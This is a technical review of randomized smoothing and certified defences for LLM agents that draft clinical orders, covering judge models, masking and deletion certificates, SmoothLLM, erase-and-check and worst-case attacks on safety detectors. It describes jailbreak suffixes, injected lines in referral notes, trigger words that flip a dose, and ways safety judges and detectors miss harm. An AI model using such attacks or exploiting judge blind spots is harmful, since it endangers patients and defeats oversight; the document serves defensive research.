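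The rule that decides whether an attack has worked needs checking by hand. In a sample of 1,024 outputs, Chen and colleagues found that a benchmark's official rule had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks. The rule searched for a particular word and often found it inside a longer one, such as "cat" in "indicate". A search for "warfarin" in a clinical answer would also wrongly count "do not combine with warfarin" as a dangerous recommendation.

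## Reducing a written answer to a decision that can be voted on

Smoothing fails on free text because the votes scatter across different wordings. It works again if a judge sorts the answers into categories and the vote counts the categories. For the referral note, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the note and have the agent draft an answer to each.
2. Have the judge, which can be a rule or another model, put each draft in a category, such as "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" or "harmless".
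3. Count the categories and calculate the certified radius as for a classifier.
4. If one category wins, return a text that belongs to it. Otherwise, abstain.

The agent and the judge together map a note to a label, so the smoothing theorem applies to the pair without a new proof. The certificate covers only that label, not the rest of the answer. The radii below assume α = 0.001 and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, although edits to words need a different kind of noise.

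The theorem limits what the judge may read. It compares the votes of one fixed function at two inputs, so the judge may see the altered copy and the draft, but not the note as it arrived. If the judge read the original note, an attack on the note would change the judge as well as the agent. The judge may also read sources that the attacker cannot alter, such as blood results in the hospital's own records.

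### Three kinds of category

| Category | What the certificate holds fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted order | Drug, dose and frequency | Explanation, warnings and advice |
| Harmful or harmless | The judge's majority verdict | Drug and dose, if the judge still passes the answer |
| Cluster of answers with the same meaning | The majority meaning | Wording, and any difference the judge overlooks |

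Extraction is the most reliable option for the order itself. If 92 of 100 drafts order apixaban 5 mg twice daily, five order 2.5 mg and three are unreadable, the lower bound is about 0.80 and the radius is 0.42. The unreadable drafts count as a separate category, so they shrink the radius without making the certificate wrong. A misread dose is more serious, as when the rule takes the first number in "not 2.5 mg but 5 mg". The vote should be on the whole order, because separate majorities for drug, dose and frequency could combine into an order that no draft contained.

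A "harmless" verdict establishes validity, as far as the judge can recognise harm, but it is a poor measure of usefulness. Suppose the noise garbles the note so badly that, of 100 drafts, 60 ask for a new copy, 30 give the right order and 10 give a dangerous one. The vote is 90 to 10 for "harmless", although only 30 of the drafts would help the patient.

Clusters suit answers with no fixed fields, such as advice to a patient. The usefulness of the certificate then depends on which answers the judge treats as having the same meaning. If the judge misses the difference between 5 mg and 50 mg, it puts both doses in one cluster.

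### Counting answers by meaning

Seferis and colleagues give an algorithm for clustering answers by meaning. It stores the first answer with a count of one. For each later answer, a language model checks whether it means the same as a stored one. If it does, the algorithm adds one to the stored answer's count. Otherwise, it stores the new answer with a count of one. It returns the stored answer with the highest count, in the wording that appeared first. If the model compares two answers at a time, 100 answers with different meanings require 4,950 comparisons.

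The algorithm picks the winning answer and counts its votes in the same batch of drafts. With only two categories, this at most doubles the chance of a wrong bound. When the categories are clusters, the batch also determines what they are, so the usual bound no longer applies. A developer can fix this by keeping the winning answer fixed and counting how many drafts in a fresh batch match it.

Two answers can also each match a third in meaning without matching each other. A judge might match "apixaban at the usual dose" with both "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily, the usual dose at her age". An attacked note produces its own clusters, perhaps with a different answer at the centre. If more than half of the drafts match each centre, at least one draft matches both, but the centres may still differ in meaning.

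Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing allows for this drift and measures it, but it needs a distance measure between outputs that reflects clinical meaning. Its practical version computes a radius around the returned output that contains enough of the other outputs, then certifies that an attack can move the output by at most three times that radius.

### The tests on LLaVA

Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless version, not the clustering algorithm. They used LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads images and text, with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as judge. The prompts asked for things like instructions for robbing a bank. In earlier work, attackers had altered the image that accompanied such a prompt until the model complied. Seferis and colleagues added noise to the image, left the text unchanged, and certified that the majority of responses stayed harmless.

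With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about half of that with 10,000, and about 60% of that with 1,000. This agrees with their scaling law, in which the radius shrinks by a factor of roughly:

1 − 1.64 · z/√n

Here n is the number of copies, and z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The factor is 0.46 for 100 copies and 0.95 for 10,000, a ratio of 0.49. Cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 100 reduced certified accuracy by less, about 15%.

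Certification on four A100 GPUs took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000. With up to about 50 copies, it took hardly longer than generating a single answer, because the GPUs could process all the copies at once. These times would be acceptable for a draft order.

One of the prompts shown in detail could not be certified because the model's responses were mostly harmful even without an attack. A few samples were enough to predict this failure, so a hospital could avoid a full run in such a case.

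The task was easy for smoothing, though, because a request for help with a bank robbery should be refused whatever the image shows, so noise that ruins the image does no harm. But noise in a scan or a referral note can destroy the facts the correct answer depends on. Seferis and colleagues leave noise for text to future work and call choosing a suitable distribution an open problem.

### When the judge makes mistakes

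Let p be the true share of harmless answers among the drafts, and q the share that the judge passes as harmless. Seferis and colleagues assume that there are only two kinds of answer and that the judge mistakes each for the other with the same probability e. The judge then passes a harmless answer with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e:

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Solving for p gives their correction:

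p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

Seferis and colleagues put the lower confidence bound for q into this formula to get a lower bound for p. If the bound for q is 0.85 and e is 5%, the bound for p is 0.89. The correction raises the bound because, under these assumptions, random mistakes always move the vote closer to a tie. They conclude that a developer who doesn't know e can leave the correction out, and that the uncorrected radius is safe with any judge that errs less than half the time.

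The theorem is correct, but its assumption of equal error rates rarely holds. Suppose 40% of the drafts are harmless, and the judge passes all of those but also 40% of the harmful ones. It then passes 0.40 + 0.60 · 0.40, or 64%, of all drafts. With 100 drafts, 64 votes are too few to certify the answer, so the smoothed model abstains. With 1,000, the lower bound on the pass rate is about 0.59, and the system certifies the answer as harmless although 60% of the drafts are harmful. A larger sample would make this false certificate look more secure, because the lower bound would move closer to 0.64.

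This judge is wrong on 24% of the drafts, well under half. Putting e = 0.24 into the correction gives p = 77%, which is further from the true 40% than the uncorrected 64%. The certificate still correctly guarantees that the judge's verdicts would stay mostly "harmless" under a permitted attack, but it is wrong about whether the drafts are actually harmless.

### A bound based on missed harms

The remedy is to treat the two kinds of mistake separately. Let s be the share of harmless answers that the judge passes, and m the share of harmful answers that it passes, which are the missed harms. Then q = ps + (1 − p)m, and so:

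p = (q − m)/(s − m)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction, which comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Seferis and colleagues' formula is the special case where s = 1 − e and m = e.

For a safety certificate, the developer can do without s. Since s is at most 1, setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible value of p:

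p ≥ (q − m)/(1 − m)

In the example, this gives (0.64 − 0.40)/0.60, or exactly 40%, so the system doesn't certify the answer. The bound is still valid if m is set too high, but the symmetric correction becomes unsafe if e is set too high. The table shows the certified radius for 100 drafts.

| Upper limit on missed harms (m) | 100 of 100 judged harmless | 90 of 100 judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
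| 0% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 0.16 |

A unanimous vote seems reliable even with a poor judge, but only if the miss rate m holds for the note in question. A judge that misses 10% of harmful answers overall might miss a tenth of them on every note, or all of them on one note in ten. In the second case, the judge can call all 100 harmful drafts for a note harmless, giving a radius of 0.72. An average miss rate therefore does not support a certificate for an individual patient.

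### Judges that share the agent's blind spots

A judge is most likely to miss all the harmful drafts for a note when it makes the same error as the agent. Suppose both models treat age alone as a reason to halve the usual dose of apixaban. All 100 drafts for the 82-year-old patient would then order 2.5 mg, and the judge would pass every one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern in general benchmarks, where judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. As a result, they overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones.

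Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates a and b, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

ab + ρ · √(a(1 − a)) · √(b(1 − b))

If two models are each wrong on 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 3.7%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces it to 2.8%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.3 reduces it to 1.7%.

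Accuracy therefore matters more than variety. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activations, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared acceptance rose slightly. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading judges carries about two votes' worth of independent information. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different type of judging model.

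*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for panels. The judges' errors in its mixed committees had a low enough correlation for majority voting to improve robustness. A panel can therefore help, but a developer should measure its joint miss rate rather than multiply the judges' individual miss rates.

Some shared errors show up without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A hospital could ask the judge whether an order is safe and, separately, whether it is unsafe. This check would not catch the judge that recommends halving the dose, because its answers would be consistent.

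### Calibrating the judge against clinicians

To estimate m, clinicians label a set of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developer counts how many of the harmful answers the judge passed. Overall agreement is a poor substitute because, if 7% of answers are harmful, a judge that passes everything agrees with clinicians 93% of the time while missing every harmful answer.

The measured rates at which model judges miss bad answers vary widely. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted half of the user's last message in health conversations and tested whether models still answered confidently. Four leading models then judged the answers, and clinicians labelled 50 of them. The stricter of two independent clinicians found 24 overconfident. GPT-5.5 judged 17 of these appropriate, but wrongly rejected only one good answer.

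*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared judges with a consensus of clinicians on 106 ratings of "high potential for harm". Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of an agent's work in a simulated hospital system and inserted one error into each. Six open models then judged the records.

| Judge | Type of harm or error | Missed |
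|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Overconfident answer | 71% |
| Four leading judges, all of which must pass the answer | Overconfident answer | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | High potential for harm, suicide risk | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | High potential for harm, suicide risk | 15% |
| Six open models, average | Dose ten times too high or too low | 7% |
| Six open models, average | Misreported clinical value | 51% |

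When an answer had to pass all four judges, the miss rate in Afrasyab's sample fell by more than half, and only three answers were wrongly rejected. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is small and the clinicians disagreed on 26% of the answers. The developer should decide in advance whose standard to use, and the stricter clinician's is the safer choice for m.

Ghafouri's results show why one overall miss rate is not enough. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none. A majority vote caught only 35% of misreported values, compared with 49% for the average judge. In some cases, a judge wrote that the value contradicted the record but still gave a verdict of "safe". A rule-based checker that compared values with the record caught 70% of misreported values. Together, the checker and a majority vote of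 the judges caught 97% of all inserted errors.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is given. When Ghafouri's judges were given only the agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left that answer unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct records. Giving them the hospital system's actual responses helped most. Adding the agent's reasoning made misreported values harder to detect.

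Judges can also be too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main judge called 44% of clinical answers unsafe, while a majority of the human raters called only 6.7% unsafe. In smoothing, such false alarms are less dangerous than missed harms because they cause abstentions rather than false certificates. They would still make the system nearly useless, because a vote of 56 to 44 over 100 drafts is too close to certify.

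In a later test by the same researchers, the judge rarely missed an unsafe answer, but the estimate rested on only six to eight such answers. Even if a judge catches all eight, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is 31%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 unsafe answers with no misses. The researchers rightly selected prompts likely to produce unsafe answers without looking at the judge's verdicts, because selecting flagged answers would have hidden the misses.

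The calibration applies only to the agent and judge it was measured on. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as s − m, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. A hospital that updates its agent should therefore recalibrate the judge. The labelled set should include answers to attacked notes, since those answers may contain the kinds of harm that the judge misses most often.

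An average miss rate is the right quantity for a claim about many patients. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit, allowing for uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a judge flags 85% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. An agent exactly at the limit would have 13.75% of its answers flagged. If those rates were estimated from 200 harmful and 400 harmless answers, and the judge then checks 10,000 new ones, the agent passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 11.3%, which corresponds to a true failure rate below about 1.8%. Most of the gap between 13.75% and 11.3% comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, so this test needs many labelled harmless answers, whereas the bound based on m doesn't.

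### Which text to show

After the vote selects a category, the system still has to choose a text to show. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) takes a vote on whether the responses to altered copies of a prompt are harmful, then returns a random response that agrees with the majority. Seferis and colleagues return the first wording in the winning cluster. Center smoothing returns the draft closest to the others, which at least avoids an outlier.

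All of these return one full draft, but the certificate covers only the draft's category. In the earlier example, where the judge passed 64% of the drafts, 24 of every 64 that passed were harmful, so picking one of them at random would return a harmful draft 37.5% of the time. Even a sound certificate leaves some risk, because barely more than half of the drafts may be harmless at the edge of the certified radius. If the judge passes 90% of harmless drafts and 10% of harmful ones, about one in ten of the drafts it passes there will be harmful.

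When the drafts vote only on an extracted order, the certificate doesn't cover the sentences around the dose. An attacker could make all 100 drafts add "no bleeding risk identified" when the note records a bleed, and the votes would not change. Ghafouri's results suggest that a judge may well miss this kind of error, because the false clinical statement appears beside a correct order.

The developer could include the bleeding history and kidney function in the category, so that drafts count as votes for the same answer only if they also agree on those facts, but this splits the vote. If each of five items matches in 95% of drafts, independently of the others, all five match in only 77%.

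It is safer to print the certified order from a fixed template and show any explanation from a draft separately, labelled as not certified. Alternatively, the agent can write a new explanation from the certified order and the hospital's own records, without access to the referral note. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change either source, and so cannot influence the explanation. However, the explanation will omit anything found only in the referral note, which may include the reason for the referral.

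## Adding noise to text and computing how many edits are covered

Gaussian noise works on images because a pixel brightness of 120 can become 123.4 and still be a brightness. A language model also stores tokens as numbers, but these are only positions in a list. If "apixaban" were token 4,017, adding 3 might give the token for "umbrella". Adding noise to the embeddings avoids this, but the certificate then covers only changes within a certain distance in embedding space, and replacing a token with an unrelated one usually changes the embedding by a large distance.

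Smoothing works with any noise, Gaussian or not, that often turns the original note and the attacked note into the same noisy copy. This overlap is necessary because the base model treats identical copies the same way. For text, a developer can create it by hiding, deleting or replacing tokens. The table lists the main schemes, including one that erases tokens systematically instead of at random.

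| What happens to each copy | Edits covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Words become synonyms | Any number of swaps within a fixed table | None |
| A mask hides some tokens | A limited number of replaced tokens | None, in the form derived below |
| Some tokens disappear | A limited number of replaced, inserted or deleted tokens | None |
| Some characters change | Strings added to a harmful prompt | The attack fails after a few character changes |
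| A systematic search erases tokens | Tokens added to a harmful prompt | None |
| Similar words fill the masked gaps | A limited number of replaced words | The model does equally well whichever words it sees |
| Gaussian noise shifts the embeddings of selected tokens | Replaced tokens, limited in number and distance | None stated, but the input length is fixed |

### The masking certificate

Suppose the referral note has N tokens. For each copy, the procedure keeps k of them at random and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. The attacker has altered r tokens without adding or removing any. Let P be the chance that a copy keeps none of the altered tokens:

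P = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The certificate follows in four steps.

1. A copy that keeps none of the altered tokens is identical to a copy of the original note with the same positions masked, so the base model gives the same answer.
2. The attacker can therefore influence only a fraction 1 − P of the copies. In the worst case, all of these switch from the leading answer to the runner-up.
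3. The leader's share falls from p_A to no less than p_A − (1 − P), and the runner-up's rises from p_B to no more than p_B + (1 − P).
4. The leader still wins if p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P).

Suppose the 100-token note has 20 tokens kept, and the leading order has at least 95% of the vote and the runner-up at most 5%, for a guaranteed lead of 0.90. If the attacker alters two tokens, the probability that both are among the 80 masked tokens is P = (80/100) · (79/99) = 0.638. The required lead is then 0.72, so the certificate covers two edits. With three altered tokens, P drops to 0.508 and the required lead rises to 0.98, so the certificate does not cover three edits.

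Using more copies helps only a little. About 850 copies that all gave the same answer would establish a lead large enough to cover three edits. No number of copies can cover four edits, because 60% of the copies would contain an altered token. If each copy keeps half the note, a single altered token appears in half the copies. The lead would then have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the certificate doesn't cover even one edit.

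| Tokens kept out of 100 | Edits covered with a lead of 0.90 | Copies that show two given tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 2 | 3.8% |
| 30 | 1 | 8.8% |
| 50 | 0 | 24.7% |

### What twenty tokens tell the agent

The last column matters for negated phrases such as "no history of bleeding". With 20 tokens kept, 3.8% of copies contain both "no" and "bleeding", and 16.2% contain "bleeding" without the "no". When the agent sees "bleeding", the "no" is therefore missing about four times out of five.

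The problem is even worse for the dose, which depends on the patient's age, weight and creatinine. If each value is a single token, all three are visible in only 0.7% of copies. The agent can reach 95% agreement on 5 mg only by ordering the usual dose when it can't see those values. It would also order 5 mg for a patient who needs 2.5 mg, and the certificate would look just as strong. A more careful agent would ask for the missing values, so the vote would certify "hold the order".

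Masking suits decisions that many parts of the note support. If ten of the 100 tokens indicate atrial fibrillation, at least one of them remains unmasked in 90% of copies. Voting could therefore work for deciding which clinic should receive the letter, although it would not work for deciding the dose.

A developer can also exempt from the noise any tokens that the attacker cannot alter, such as blood results inserted from the hospital's own system. The exemption must depend on a token's source rather than its type, because if the procedure kept every number, an attacker could turn an ordinary word into a number and the altered token would appear in every noised copy.

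### Synonym tables

Synonym replacement hides less of the note. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word a list of up to 100 replacements with similar embeddings and creates each noisy copy by drawing a random word from every list. The attacker may only swap words for synonyms in a separate, stricter table.

The guarantee depends on how much the replacement lists of a word and its synonyms have in common. For each word, let q be the smallest overlap between its list and that of any permitted synonym, as a share of the list. If the attacker may swap all L words, no answer's vote share can change by more than:

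1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L

The lead must exceed twice this figure. Suppose ten words in the note have an overlap of 98% and the rest have 100%. Each vote share can then change by at most 0.18, so a lead of 0.37 guarantees that the order stays the same even if the attacker swaps every word. A word has an overlap of 100% when it, its synonyms and their synonyms form a closed group of no more than 100 words, because every word in the group then has the same list.

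On film reviews, one attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary BERT classifier from 91% to 20.1%, while the smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. For a smaller network, lists of 20 words gave an accuracy of 88.5% and a certified accuracy of 65.6%, lists of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and lists of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%. Certified accuracy on product reviews was much lower, at 24.9%, though the best earlier method reached only 14.0%.

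The proof holds for any classifier but covers only edits within the table. Ye and colleagues built their table automatically from embeddings, which for clinical text could put "mild" and "severe" in the same group. A clinician-approved table would closely match the first entries on the keep list. Small closed groups would make the guarantee strong, but the guarantee would still not protect against an injected instruction.

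### Deleting instead of masking

Synonym and masking certificates don't cover the insertion of even a single word. Adding one token to a 100-token note gives it 101 positions, and masking doesn't change the length, so none of its masked copies matches a masked copy of the original. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) covers insertions by deleting each word with probability p_del and closing the gaps. When the inserted word is deleted, the remaining text could also have come from the original note.

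The certificate covers any mixture of replaced, inserted and deleted words, up to a total of:

r = ln(1 − (p_A − p_B)/2) / ln(p_del), rounded down

With 80% of words deleted and a lead of 0.90, the formula gives 2.68, which rounds down to two edits. It also gives the same numbers as masking for the other deletion rates in the table above, so the wider protection does not reduce the radius.

Huang and colleagues tested deletion on five classification tasks with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, using 4,000 copies for each certificate. Two of the tasks, classifying film reviews and detecting spam emails, used texts that averaged about 230 words and a deletion rate of 90%. The median certificate covered two edits for the reviews and six for the emails, the most that this deletion rate allows. Accuracy without attack fell from 93.5% to 88.3% on the reviews but hardly changed on the emails. Huang and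 colleagues suggest that results were worse on the reviews because sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not". A spam email probably contains many signs that it is spam, but a dose, like the sentiment of a review, can depend on a single word.

The best deletion rate depends on the length of the text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method from the same group that keeps roughly the same number of words however long the text is. If that number is 20, a 100-word note loses 80% of its words and a 400-word letter loses 95%. An attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate, so the older formula no longer applies, and the paper gives a new proof that accounts for the change. Across four tasks, the average certified radius grew by more than half, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The paper acknowledges that edit distance is only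 a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

### Shortcuts in the proof

The certificates reported for RanMASK, the standard masking method for text classifiers, are larger than the derivation above allows. *MaskPure* (2024) gives RanMASK's results on short news items. With 90% of words masked, the median certificate covered five edits and accuracy was 91.1%. With 40% masked, the median certificate covered one edit and accuracy was 96.2%. But at 40% masking, 60% of the copies contain the altered word, so the proved condition covers no edits.

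One reason a certificate can be too large is that it relies on an estimate of β, the share of votes that the leading answer originally received among copies containing the attacked words. An attack can remove only those votes, so a smaller β gives a larger certificate. Nobody knows β in advance, because it depends on which words the attacker chooses. RanMASK and *MaskPure* replace it with the leading answer's overall vote share, which assumes that the model does equally well whichever words are left in the copy. An attacker will choose the words the model relies on most, and for those β can be as high as 1.

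*CluCERT* uses the same shortcut and acknowledges the independence assumption in its appendix. Suppose the leading order has 70% of the vote, the only alternative has 30%, and each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens. The proved condition then covers two edits, while the shortcut covers three. The difference is smaller when the vote is nearly unanimous.

The method has two further gaps. First, it fills each masked position with a synonym of the hidden word, so an altered word can still influence the copy after masking, but the proof treats such copies as identical to copies made from the original text. Second, it discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed and counts votes only in the largest cluster of the rest, although the formula for P assumes a random sample of all masks. The average radii reported for GPT-3.5 (1.58 words on film reviews, 3.51 on news and 1.16 on mathematics problems)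 are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

### A condition that covers too much

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply masking to large language models in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, divides the input into fixed parts, such as the system's own instructions, and a part the attacker can alter, and masks only the second. It stops the model from attending to the hidden tokens instead of inserting a mask symbol, so the visible tokens keep their positions. Each masked copy of the input gets a verdict of "refuse" or "comply", and a vote among these verdicts decides the outcome.

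Ordinary language models cope badly with such fragments, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on masked prompts. For each training example, they drew the number of visible tokens at random and trained the model to give the correct safety label anyway:

minimise E [ −ln P(y | masked x) ]

Training a language model on partly masked text is the counterpart of training an image classifier on noisy images. It makes sense for harmful requests, which are often recognisable from a few words. On referral notes, the same loss would reward the agent for guessing the dose when the creatinine is hidden, so the training target for those copies should be a request for the missing value. With 70% of tokens visible, the complete system reduced the success rate of one gradient-based attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but the experiments did not test the system without this training, so its contribution is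 unknown.

The certificate is wrong as printed. The main text and the theorem both state this condition:

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P

In the 100-token example, P is 0.057 for 12 edits and 0.044 for 13. The required lead for 12 edits is 0.885, so a lead of 0.90 would cover 12 edits instead of two. But the proof in the paper's theoretical appendix derives 2(1 − P), which does not give the inequality in the theorem, although the paper states that it does. A later proposition in the same appendix again uses the correct form.

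With only two possible answers, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the printed condition simplifies to p_A > 1 − P. This guarantees only that the leader's share stays above zero after the attack, but it must stay above one half for the leader to win.

For example, suppose the agent orders 5 mg on 95% of the copies of the original note, but orders 50 mg whenever it sees a certain trigger word. An attacker who writes that word in 12 places gets it into 94% of the copies. The 5 mg order then gets at most 6% of the vote, even though the printed condition certifies it.

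The reported radii have the same problem. With 70% of tokens visible, Cheng and colleagues report an average certificate of 14.6 tokens against that attack. The proved condition covers no edits at this setting, because any one altered token appears in 70% of the copies. The printed condition covers at most seven edits, even when all 100,000 copies vote the same way, so it can't produce an average of 14.6 either. The attack results may still be useful as a test of the defence, but the paper gives no valid certificate at this setting.

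### Fragile attacks and erased prompts

SmoothLLM changes characters instead of hiding words. Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of the characters in the nonsense strings that automated attacks add to harmful requests reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change. SmoothLLM therefore inserts or replaces random characters anywhere in the prompt, either in scattered places or in one continuous patch, before taking its vote on whether the responses are harmful.

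Its guarantee assumes that the added string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters have changed. The chance that the attack fails on one copy can then be calculated by counting, and the vote across copies raises the chance of failure further. If the attack fails on each copy 80% of the time, it fails on at least half of ten copies 99.4% of the time.

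The assumption is about the attack, so an attacker can break it. For example, the line "also order ibuprofen" in a referral letter still makes sense with two letters wrong. Character noise can also create false facts where a mask would leave an obvious gap. If the noise replaces 10% of characters at random, a creatinine of "1.1" stays intact in only about 73% of copies, and some of the others may contain a believable wrong number.

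Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), needs no such assumption and no random noise. The system runs a safety filter on the prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens erased. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the prompt as harmful. If an attacker adds up to d tokens to a harmful request, one of the erased versions is the original request, so the attack succeeds only if the filter would also miss that request on its own.

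The number of times the filter runs depends on where the attacker may add tokens. It runs 21 times to cover up to 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt, but about 167,000 times to cover up to three tokens added anywhere in a 100-token prompt. More checks also cause more false alarms. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the maximum number of added tokens covered (d) grows, especially with Llama 2 as the filter.

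The guarantee ensures that a harmful text stays flagged after someone adds to it. It does not cover a harmful line added to a harmless referral letter. Erasing that line leaves the harmless letter, and checking that letter cannot show whether the line was there.

### The worst case for a safety detector

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, first attacked existing defences with full access to both the model and the defence. Their attack appends 20 tokens and improves on earlier attacks by ensuring that the text splits into the same tokens during the search as in real use. On three open models, four defences without randomness, including a filter for improbable text and defences that add text to the prompt, kept between 0% and 2% robustness. Chen and colleagues stress that such defences remain the most practical, because real attackers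 usually know less about the model and its defence.

Randomised defences still held in 62% to 88% of cases, but this share is only an upper limit on their robustness. A 20-token suffix has room for "do not answer this question", which can make a detector classify a harmful prompt as safe. A successful attack therefore exists, and the random noise only stopped the search from finding it. Establishing a lower limit on robustness requires a proof.

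The proof works for any kind of noise and treats the problem as a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy copy is an item. Its weight is its probability when the noise starts from the original prompt, and its value is its probability when the noise starts from the attacked one. The copies that the detector flags have a total weight of p_A. The worst possible detector flags copies with the same total weight but the smallest possible total value. To find it, the algorithm takes copies in order of value divided by weight, lowest first, until their total weight reaches p_A. The total value of these copies is the share that the detector is guaranteed to flag under attack.

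Masking produces only two kinds of item. Suppose each token is masked with probability b and the attacker has altered d tokens. A fraction bᵈ of the masked copies hides all the altered tokens, and each of these copies is equally likely to arise from either prompt. The original prompt's other copies cannot arise from the attacked prompt, so their value is zero and the worst detector takes them first. The guaranteed share is therefore p_A − (1 − bᵈ), the same bound as in the third step of the masking certificate.

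At the same noise rate and vote share, replacing tokens with random words from the vocabulary gives a radius at least as large as masking does, because any noisy copy can arise from either prompt, which increases the overlap. This advantage nearly disappears with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. A stricter version of the knapsack, in which the detector must flag a copy entirely or not at all, gives a slightly better bound. Neither version of the knapsack can give a better bound without more information about the model.

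Chen and colleagues applied the method to detectors of harmful requests. The table shows the average number of changes covered on AdvBench, a set of such requests, with 10% noise. The last row is an upper limit, which exists because some changes alter a request's meaning. For example, changing "bomb" to "cake" makes a request harmless.

| Detector | Masked tokens | Random tokens | Random characters (characters covered) |
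|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |
| Human limit | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

Against suffixes, where only the end of the prompt needs noise, random replacement at a rate of 25% covered an average of 6.41 tokens. The abstract attributes this figure to GPT-4o, but the table it comes from is labelled Llama 3 8B. The average rose to 11.47 tokens with 50% noise. Both averages are below the 20 tokens that attackers commonly use.

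A certificate of 2.02 tokens is possible with only 10% noise, even though keeping half the tokens covered nothing in the masking example, because the threshold is much lower. A majority vote requires a share above 50%. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0046%. If that share of copies is flagged on average, a batch of 100,000 has a 99% chance of containing at least one flagged copy. With two altered tokens and 10% masking, 1% of copies hide both, which is far above the threshold.

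Such a low threshold is reasonable for a detector that almost never flags a harmless request, because even one flagged copy is then strong evidence. Chen and colleagues wrote the detector's instructions so that it flagged none of the ordinary requests in their tests. In a vote between apixaban 5 mg and 2.5 mg, neither answer is strong evidence when only one copy gives it, so we cannot infer from the figure of 2.02 how many edits a drug order could withstand.

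The same problem arises when a judge labels the agent's written answers as safe or unsafe, as in the vote described in the previous section. Chen and colleagues define a certificate for this case but warn that it may give no practical bound, and they certify only detectors. Under the masking formula, even if every answer to the noisy copies of the original prompt is safe, the guaranteed share of safe answers after d edits is only bᵈ. With 10% masking, that is 10% after one edit and 1% after two. To guarantee that 99% of answers stay safe after one edit, the developer would have to mask 99% of the tokens, which leaves one token of the referral note. Guaranteeing a majority of safe answers after one edit needs less masking, but the agent would still have to answer from less than half the note. Chen and colleagues suggest that a better bound would need facts about the particular network, such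 as a limit on how fast its output can change.

### Noise on images and embeddings

Some clinical agents read a scan together with the referral note, so an attacker may alter both. Separate certificates for the image and the text do not cover a joint attack, because each holds only if the other input is unchanged. Two papers at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference combine discrete and continuous noise, one to protect text and images together and the other to protect text alone.

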